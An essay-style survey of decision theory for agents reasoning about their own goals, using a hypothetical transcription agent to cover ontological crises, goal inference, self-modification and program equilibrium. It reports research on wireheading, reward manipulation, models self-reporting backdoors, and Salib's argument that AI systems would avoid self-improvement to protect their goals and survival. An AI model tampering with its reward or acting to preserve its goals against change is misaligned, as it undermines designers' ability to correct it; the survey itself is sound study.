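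Bostrom points out that storing and processing a goal takes resources, so an agent may do better to discard a part of its goal that will probably never make a difference. For example, the transcriber's goal might include detailed rules for musical notation, and keeping them in memory might slow it down by 200 pages. If there is a 1% chance that the archive contains any music, and transcribing music without the rules would be as bad as losing 5,000 pages, then the rules save only 50 pages on average and the transcriber should delete them. It should save a copy on a disk first if that takes less effort. Omohundro mentions the same exception but thinks it unlikely to matter often. An agent has to understand what a part does and when it applies to make this calculation, so it can't safely use the calculation as a reason not to find out.

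Bostrom also distinguishes changing one's goals from changing one's beliefs about them. If the transcriber decides that guessed pages never counted, it has revised a belief about its goal, and the goal itself may not have changed. The distinction is harder to draw when the agent's whole understanding of the world changes.

### When the world turns out to be different

An agent's goal may refer to things that its later, better theories don't contain. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that was taught classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, it may no longer be able to use its goal to judge which states of the world are good. He calls this an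 ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world contains.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the old goal. He considers models in which the world is always in one of finitely many states, each action leads to a new state with some probability, and each state produces observations with some probability. The agent looks for a translation φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and another translation in the opposite direction. In a good pair of translations, each model can simulate the other. The agent could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get almost the same prediction as if it had used the new model throughout. Once it has found the pair that makes the total mismatch smallest, it gives each new state s the utility

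U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′),

where the sum runs over the old states s′, and φ(s′ | s) is the probability that s corresponds to s′.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. The table shows the translation his program found. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the four locations.

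| Location in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was the third location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the translation gives the middle location half credit, although the old goal did not determine how good that location would be.

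De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, his program needed several attempts to find a good translation. The method also relies entirely on how the states behave. Suppose the transcriber discovers that the "pages" it has been counting are photographs, and that some pages were photographed twice. Whether the second photograph counts probably depends on why transcriptions mattered, which the agent can't learn from how photographs behave.

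An agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because its inputs stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc rejects this approach for most purposes because the reward only stands in for changes in the world that the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate the reward.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If the transcriber has no explicit statement of its goal, it could try to infer one from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little this can establish. They discuss an AI system inferring a person's goals, but their argument also applies to an agent studying its own record. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. The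 observer tries to split this behaviour, the policy π, into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns scores into actions. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Suppose that the transcriber handles every word with this program:

1. If the word is illegible, mark a gap.
2. Otherwise, write the word.

At least three pairs fit it exactly:

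| Score for doing what the program does | Score for doing anything else | Planner | How good the program is by these scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Choose the action with the highest score | Perfect |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the action with the lowest score | As bad as possible |
| 0 | 0 | Ignore the scores and follow the two lines | As good as any other program |

The three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no test of behaviour can separate them, but they imply different answers about whether the transcriber should improve itself. A fourth pair is closer to what a person would say. In it, the transcriber wants an accurate record but gives up too easily on faded ink, and this is the only pair that identifies something worth fixing.

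When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three pairs in the table are about as simple as any pair could be, because each adds only a few instructions to the policy itself. The fourth pair has to specify how faded the ink must be before the transcriber gives up, and how much accuracy it loses as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of a person's goals and biases contains a lot of such detail and so is longer than the trivial ones. They offer this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

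A second result doesn't depend on that conjecture. If an observer takes any pair that fits, reverses the sign of every score and makes the planner treat high scores as low ones, the new pair also fits and is almost exactly as simple. So an observer who prefers simpler pairs still can't tell even whether the transcriber is trying to preserve the archive's contents or corrupt them. Both results assume a programming language in which such reversals take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. The problem remains if the observer also takes the programs' running time into account.

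People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The transcriber could use its designers' assumptions, for example that nobody builds a transcription program to ruin documents.

### Reading a goal in the code

The transcriber also has access to its own code, which an outside observer usually doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann use an example from poker to discuss whether this would help. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet, and her choice fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and she may take his confidence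 as a sign that he has the cards.

If Alice were a program, her code might show which goal she had. In one version, a routine estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she calls if it is above a half. In the other, a routine estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and she calls if it is below a half. But a reader could tell her goal from the code only if the names in it were accurate. A routine named for its use of the cards might do something else.

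The transcriber can check such names in its scaffold. If a variable called "pages_finished" goes up after one quick pass over a page, it doesn't count finished pages in the sense a reader would expect. In an agent that scores each option and takes the highest, the lines of code that calculate the score come close to being the goal. The two-line program has no such lines, and reading it tells the transcriber only what it already knew from the program's behaviour.

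An agent's weights contain no labels that name its goals. The agent may know what its designers rewarded during training, but Salib warns that a system can learn to pursue something else. He describes an AI system that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it could not use. If the system had read its reward function, it would have concluded that it wanted to open chests, but its behaviour suggests that it had come to value keys at least as much.

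### What models can report about their dispositions

An agent built on a language model could ask the model what it tends to do. Betley, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, without including any description of it. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky gambles described themselves as willing to take risks, and those trained on insecure code reported that their code was insecure. Some models could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, but they usually couldn't state what the trigger was. This ability is now usually called behavioural self-awareness, as in the title of a follow-up to this kind of study, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*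 (2025).

*Looking Inward* reports related evidence from models trained to predict their own behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself changed too, so these models weren't just repeating a fixed self-description.

This could help the transcriber: if training has given it a habit of guessing at faded words, it may be able to report the habit before it has guessed at any. But Betley and colleagues trained one strong disposition into each model shortly before asking about it. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' answers about themselves fit other models nearly as well, which suggests that self-reports are less accurate about ordinary differences in character.

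An agent can also know its dispositions without knowing its goals. A model that correctly reports that it takes risky gambles may value large wins, or it may overestimate its chance of winning. Each explanation pairs a different goal with a different planner, but both fit the same behaviour, so the report isn't enough to determine which is correct. The difference matters if the agent wants to improve itself. Better estimates would make it more cautious if it overestimates its chances, but might not change its choices at all if it values large wins.

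### Whether to improve oneself without knowing one's goals

An agent that can't state its goals also can't be sure of passing them on. Salib argues that this gives a capable AI system good reason not to improve itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. A more capable successor with different goals could compete with the agent for resources, or destroy it.
2. The agent can copy the objective that its designers used in training, but the goals it actually learned may be different.
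3. If it trains the successor on the same objective, the successor will discover new strategies and may come to value those instead.
4. To give the successor its own learned goals, it would have to find them in its weights, where they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

He imagines an AI system that people trained to make paperclips and that came to value bending metal. It trains a better version of itself on the same objective. The new version discovers that casting is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the old version regards the change as a disaster because it values bending metal rather than paperclips as such. The argument also applies to an agent that retrains its own weights, which still has to ask first whether it wants the resulting agent to exist.

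Salib expects most AI systems to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, because recognising it takes less skill. An agent has to know that it has goals and that an improved version might not share them. Most people can understand this about AI, but few can advance the state of the art. He thinks aligning the improved version is harder still, so he predicts that AI systems of roughly human ability will prefer to stop improving themselves until they have solved that problem.

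Experiments in which agents edit their own scaffolds don't refute his argument, because he is writing about systems that decide to improve themselves to achieve their goals, and in those experiments the surrounding system made the decision. But his argument requires an agent that cares about its learned goals over the long term and can foresee losing them, and he may be too quick to assume that an agent able to do machine-learning research will meet both conditions.

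The most common objection is that many improvements, such as faster processors, more memory or a link to a search engine, would make an agent more capable without changing its goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk. He adds that a very large increase in speed could still change an agent's priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster would struggle to deal with the ordinary world. He also notes that the agent might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice. These are reasonable worries about enormous gains, but they hardly apply to a transcriber trying to become a fifth faster.

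An agent can also verify some changes to its program without knowing what its goals are. If it can prove that an edit makes the program faster without changing any output, as it might for the dictionary repair, then the new program serves those goals at least as well as the old one.

Salib argues that an agent's exact copies may compete with it even though they have the same goals, because those goals may refer to the agent that has them. For example, suppose a system wants to maximise the metal that it bends. Its copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two will compete. The agent could reduce this risk by arranging for each copy to shut down after a short task.

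These replies narrow his argument, but it still applies to retraining the weights, which may offer the largest gains. An agent that wants to retrain itself has to consider the chance that the result will no longer share its goals.

### The value of understanding oneself first

We can apply the break-even rule to self-investigation. Suppose the transcriber has 1,000 hours left and could retrain its weights in almost no time. Retraining would certainly make it a quarter faster, but with probability d it would also change its goal, making all its later work worthless by its present standards. Suppose also that it could first study itself and find out for certain whether its goal would change. In the table, a unit of work is what the transcriber now does in an hour.

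| Chance that the goal changes (d) | Retrain without checking | Leave the weights alone | Retrain only if a check is passed, when checking takes no time | Most hours worth spending on the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,188 | 1,000 | 1,238 | 40 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 167 |
| 30% | 875 | 1,000 | 1,175 | 149 |
| 60% | 500 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91 |
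| 90% | 125 | 1,000 | 1,025 | 24 |

As the danger grows, retraining becomes less attractive, and above 20% the agent shouldn't do it without a check. The danger also gives the agent a reason to study itself. A check is worth nothing when there is no danger and up to 167 hours when the danger is 20%. Above 20% its value falls, because the agent will most likely learn only that it should leave its weights alone. Salib's argument therefore supports a large investment in self-knowledge when the agent is in real doubt about a change, and a small one when it is nearly sure whether the change is safe.

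The calculation assumes that a reliable check exists. No such check currently exists for the weights of a large model, so an agent might spend all 167 hours without learning anything. It could still gain from a less ambitious investigation, such as identifying which parts of itself it can change without affecting its choices.

### When agents keep their goals

Knowing the risk doesn't protect an agent unless it also evaluates changes in the right way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine this with a formal model. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating these choices:

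| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Whether it expects its future choices to follow the change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

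"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" illustrates the difference between hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. A hedonistic agent makes the change, because it will then rate every future as perfect. An ignorant agent is indifferent. A realistic agent keeps its utility function, because its later self would otherwise have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

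Hibbard proved that an ideal agent would never modify itself; an earlier version of the proof is in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. Their realistic agent may choose freely between equally good options, and every version of itself that it adopts will still act optimally according to the original goal.

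Their theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows which of its actions would modify it and how. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on which modifications it has made. The agent must be able to apply its goal to futures in which it has a different program, though it doesn't need to put that goal into words. An agent like the two-line transcriber, whose goal is only implicit in its habits, can't do this and would have to make its goal explicit before the theorem could apply to it.

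The result is awkward for an agent that is still finding out what it wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to become one that doesn't learn, since any later goal is a mistake by the standard of its present one. The agent can avoid this if it treats its goal as fixed but not yet fully known. If the transcriber's goal is to produce whatever its designers meant by a finished page, it can expect to gain by learning more about what they meant, and it has no reason to prevent its later versions from learning it too.

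### Small errors that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent be imperfect in several ways. In one, the agent has perfect knowledge but may choose actions up to ε worse than the best available. Its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility one step later counts only γ times as much, so its expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

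A short argument limits how bad such an agent can become. Suppose that by step t its modifications have left it expecting to lose δ from then on. Seen from the first step, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's choices at the first step were within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ can't be more than ε, and therefore

δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

This limit grows exponentially with t, until it reaches everything that the agent could have achieved. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to it. With γ at 0.99, the most the agent can expect is 100. If ε is 1, the worst cases are:

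| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2.7 |
| 201 | 7.5 |
| 301 | 20 |
| 401 | 56 |
| 460 | 100 |

For example, an edit might make the agent useless from step 501 onwards. At the first step, everything after step 500 is worth only about 0.66 to the agent, which is less than the error it is liable to make, so it may accept the edit. Stronger discounting makes the decline faster. With γ at 0.9 and an initial error that is again 1% of the maximum, the limit allows a total loss by step 45.

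Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but are slightly wrong about the correct utility function, the environment or how much to discount the future. Such an agent never accepts a change it believes is worse, so its later versions make the same kind of mistake as the first, and no worse. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε in every situation, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however long it runs and however often it rewrites itself. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of 100.

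A constant loss can still be large. By the formula, an agent whose predictions of the environment are off by up to 0.01 at every step could lose as much as 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half that. The agent's ability to modify itself doesn't add to the loss.

This suggests that a roughly correct statement of the transcriber's goal may be good enough, provided it is roughly correct everywhere. A statement that is right about typed forms but completely wrong about damaged pages doesn't meet that condition. Once the transcriber has such a statement, it may gain more by checking its edits carefully than by refining the statement.

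These results rest on strong assumptions. Besides those they share with Everitt and colleagues, Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent runs forever and that no human corrects it. Their figures are worst cases, and they stress that not every such agent would do so badly. If the agent really does care less about the distant future, it has lost no more than ε by its own standards. The decline is a problem when the discounting is only a shortcut, which designers may use because planning far ahead takes too much computation. A transcriber that has 1,000 hours and counts every page equally doesn't discount at all (γ = 1), so the limit stays at ε.

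An agent that discounts might be more careful if it knew how large its errors were. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this knowledge would necessarily help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its errors more accurately would be more reluctant to modify itself. In practice, the agent could instead rely on a record of how its past edits turned out. If the transcriber's edits have fallen short of their predicted gains by 3% on average, its scaffold could reject any edit with a predicted gain below 3%.

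## When self-knowledge makes an agent worse off

Good's theorem implies that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but it assumes that nobody else sees what the agent learns. If an agent keeps a record of its own behaviour, others may read it. The theorem also assumes that gathering the information doesn't change anything the agent's success depends on, which is hard to guarantee when the agent is learning about the choice it is making.

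### A test that invites threats

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone is considering threatening the transcriber. The threatener gains 10 at the transcriber's expense if the transcriber yields, and loses 20 if it resists. Both the threatener and the transcriber think these outcomes are equally likely. A threat would then bring the threatener 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so it isn't worth making, and the transcriber loses nothing.

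Now the transcriber tests itself, perhaps by running a copy of its program on an imaginary threat, and stores the result where the threatener can read it. If the result is "resists", the threatener leaves it alone as before. If the result is "yields", the threatener makes the threat and takes the 10. The transcriber's expected loss rises from 0 to 5, even if the test takes no time.

Keeping the result private may not help. If the threatener knows that the transcriber has tested itself, silence suggests that it yields, because a transcriber that resists has good reason to publish the result. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards an honest estimate. If Alice shows her low cards, Bob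 knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents.

But once Alice sees a low card, she can save 25 cents by showing it, so she has to commit to keeping her card hidden before she looks. She would do equally well if she never looked and kept the card hidden, provided Bob knew she hadn't looked. So ignorance can help an agent that can't commit in advance. An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't need ignorance, because it does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

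An agent that can edit its own disposition could do better than staying ignorant by adopting a rule of refusing all threats and letting others check that it has done so. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. The transcriber wouldn't need to know how it would have responded before the edit. It would still suffer if a threatener failed to check, or carried out the threat anyway.

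Ignorance also protects only an agent that seems fairly likely to resist. With these payoffs, a threat is worth making if the chance that the transcriber yields is above two thirds. Suppose that chance is 80%, and that the transcriber loses 30 when it resists because the threatener then carries out the threat. If the transcriber hasn't been tested, he threatens it every time, and it loses 14 on average. If it has been tested and he can read the result, he threatens it only if it would yield, and its average loss falls to 8. And if he can copy the transcriber's program and run the test himself, the transcriber gains nothing by avoiding the test. It would do better to run the test first and repair any weakness it finds.

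### Programs that read each other

Being easy to read can also be an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 2 if both open it and 1 if neither does. If only one opens it, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 3. If they play only once, the usual prediction is that neither opens it and each gets 1.

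Tennenholtz lets the players submit programs that can read each other's text. Both could submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two programs then cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. He also proves that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. Some of these outcomes are poor. For example, two programs that cooperate only one time in a hundred, and punish any program that differs from them, are also in equilibrium.

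This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect. That would be a serious problem for an agent that improves itself. If the transcriber removed its dictionary fault, it would lose the cooperation of every copy that still had the fault.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its text reads. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It can't just simulate the other program, because two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other without end. Two FairBots that search for proofs do cooperate, by Löb's theorem.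 Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. The axioms are enough to prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
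4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

If FairBot's axioms are true, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore can't do better than mutual cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to derive a program equilibrium. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. A transcriber that repaired its dictionary fault could keep its partners, as long as they could still prove that it would cooperate.

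FairBot misses some gains because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. This second proof uses an added axiom, that arithmetic is consistent, because a FairBot defects only when there is no proof of cooperation, and arithmetic alone can't establish that no such proof exists.

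A practical FairBot could search only proofs up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) offers a simpler program that needs no proofs. With a small probability it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If the probability is 5%, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after about 20 steps on average. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that use simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they can access the same random numbers.

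These programs need very little self-knowledge. Each has its own text, which it can compare with another program's or use to work out how that program would respond to it. The agent benefits from what others can establish about it, so it may gain more by keeping the part of its code that makes such decisions short and readable than by studying the rest. Keeping that part readable is much harder if the decision depends on billions of weights.

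### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong because of what it knows about itself when nobody else is involved. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whichever sum the agent takes. The agent's code has three lines:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
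2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks reasonable, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent eventually finds the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so by the second line of its code the agent takes the $5.
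3. The world pays out $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from its code and the world's.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is logically true because it is about this agent, which never takes the $10. It looks false because an agent that took the $10 would get it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The agent can't correct the error by thinking for longer, since more thinking only confirms P. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* adds that an adversary could show such an agent a spurious proof to make it take any action the adversary wanted.

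Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. The usual formula for the probability of a result B, given an action A, is P(B & A)/P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take A, this is 0/0, so the agent can't say what would happen if it did.

The agent could search for proofs of what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it finds. In this simple world, it would quickly prove that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, and it would take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they barely lengthen when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a spurious proof first.

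Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of itself, since even an agent that knows its code can't be certain about its hardware. But if it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still make the same argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty can also give it strange expectations. Suppose the transcriber checks every page twice, and believes that it would skip the second check only if something had damaged its circuits. It will then expect pages to be ruined when it skips the check, so it will keep checking everything twice and never find out whether the second check is necessary.

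The agent could find out by occasionally taking a different action at random. If it took the $5 this way 1% of the time, it would lose an average of 5 cents per choice. The agent also mustn't be able to predict when it will do this, so the method deliberately limits its self-knowledge. The results can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

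*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* reports a fix in which the agent is willing to defy any proof that it will take a particular action. For example, it could first search for a proof that it won't take the $10, and take the $10 if it finds one. If its axioms are true, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false by taking the $10. This blocks the spurious proof of P, which would lead to a proof that the agent takes the $5. However, the agent can no longer prove in advance what it will do, and a partner like FairBot might need stronger axioms than the agent's own to prove that the agent will cooperate.

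People don't seem to have this problem. They can compare the amounts of money without reasoning about themselves, and an ordinary planning program does much the same. It treats its action as an input, tries each value in its model of the world, and compares the results. This is good enough for a transcriber deciding which box to open next. It can fail when the world contains copies or accurate predictions of the agent, as it does for two FairBots, because changing the agent's action while leaving everything else fixed ignores how the others would respond. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it reveals a gap in the theory of choice, and they say they aren't worried about intelligent machines getting into trouble by inferring their own actions. The problem therefore gives a practical agent little reason to avoid learning about itself.

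### Predicting the choice one is making

An agent that can't prove what it will do might try to simulate itself instead. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts what a man, Bob, will do after he sees its prediction. Bob intends to do the opposite, so either the prediction is wrong or he fails. The same is true if Bob makes the prediction himself. An agent therefore can't always predict its own choice correctly and still be free to defy the prediction.

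Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its options while it is still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no role in a decision, because the decision depends on how good the options are, and an option doesn't become better because the agent is likely to take it. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) supports this conclusion with an argument about bets. Suppose the transcriber prefers opening a box of letters to opening a box of forms, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it opens the letters. It should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because it can make the ticket win. If the price it would pay measures how strongly it believes it will open the letters, it is already certain that it will. It then can't regard opening the forms as a real possibility, so its principles of choice have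 no option left to rule out.

Levi concludes that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own options while it is deliberating. He claims only that these probabilities would be useless to the agent, not that they would be incoherent. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes Levi's conclusion from the weaker claim that an agent shouldn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and criticises the arguments for the stronger claim.

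In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between bets and beliefs. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice interferes with that choice in a similar way. He also points out that an agent usually has plenty of evidence about what it will choose, including its past choices and perhaps a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

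Hájek's reply to Levi's worry about having nothing left to rule out applies especially well to bounded agents. Even if the transcriber were certain to choose the best box, it might not yet have worked out which one that was. An ideal reasoner would see the answer immediately and wouldn't need to deliberate. Hájek also cites theories in which these probabilities are central to deliberation. In Brian Skyrms's theory, an agent starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of options that look better than its current mixture, and then recalculates. It repeats this until it has nearly settled on one option.

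Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate actions are so closely tied to the causes of those actions that the agent can create new evidence about what it will do, and that this evidence outweighs earlier correlations. If the transcriber has opened forms first on nine days out of ten, its log is good evidence that it will do so today, but once it decides to open letters first, that decision is better evidence. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is largely about terminology, or about which model of belief one uses. In another paper, they argue that Joyce's position amounts to Spohn and Levi's in different words. They are probably right about much of this, since both sides agree that a forecast shouldn't bind an agent that is still choosing.

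Spohn and Levi's view implies that an agent that can simulate itself should simulate the results of each option but spend no time predicting which one it will take, because that prediction would have no value for the decision. Self-AIXI works roughly like this, since it takes whichever present action looks best, even if its self-model gave that action a low probability.

Hájek and Joyce's view allows the agent to use the simulation as evidence. The transcriber might discover that it was about to choose forms out of habit, and look at the letters again. It would then have to revise the forecast, since the simulation didn't include this second look. Hájek would also prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic, instead of calculating them by the usual formula. An agent that was certain it would take the $10 could then have a sensible belief about what taking the $5 would bring, without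 dividing by zero. That belief would have to come from its designers or its past experience.

In practice, an agent would spend about the same amount of time predicting its current choice under either of the two views. Exactly simulating a choice normally takes at least as much computation as making it. Under both views, the agent can also predict its later choices, which is usually more useful.

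A prediction about a later choice can still bring about what it predicts. If the transcriber expects to spend its last 100 hours checking pages, it may rush through the first 900 hours at 1,050 pages an hour and then need the last 100 for checking. It would finish 945,000 pages. If it expects not to check, it may work carefully at 1,000 pages an hour for all 1,000 hours and finish a million pages that don't need checking. Either prediction would come true, so the transcriber can't use accuracy to choose between them. It has to compare how many pages each plan would produce. If it accepts the first prediction that proves consistent, it could finish 55,000 fewer pages.
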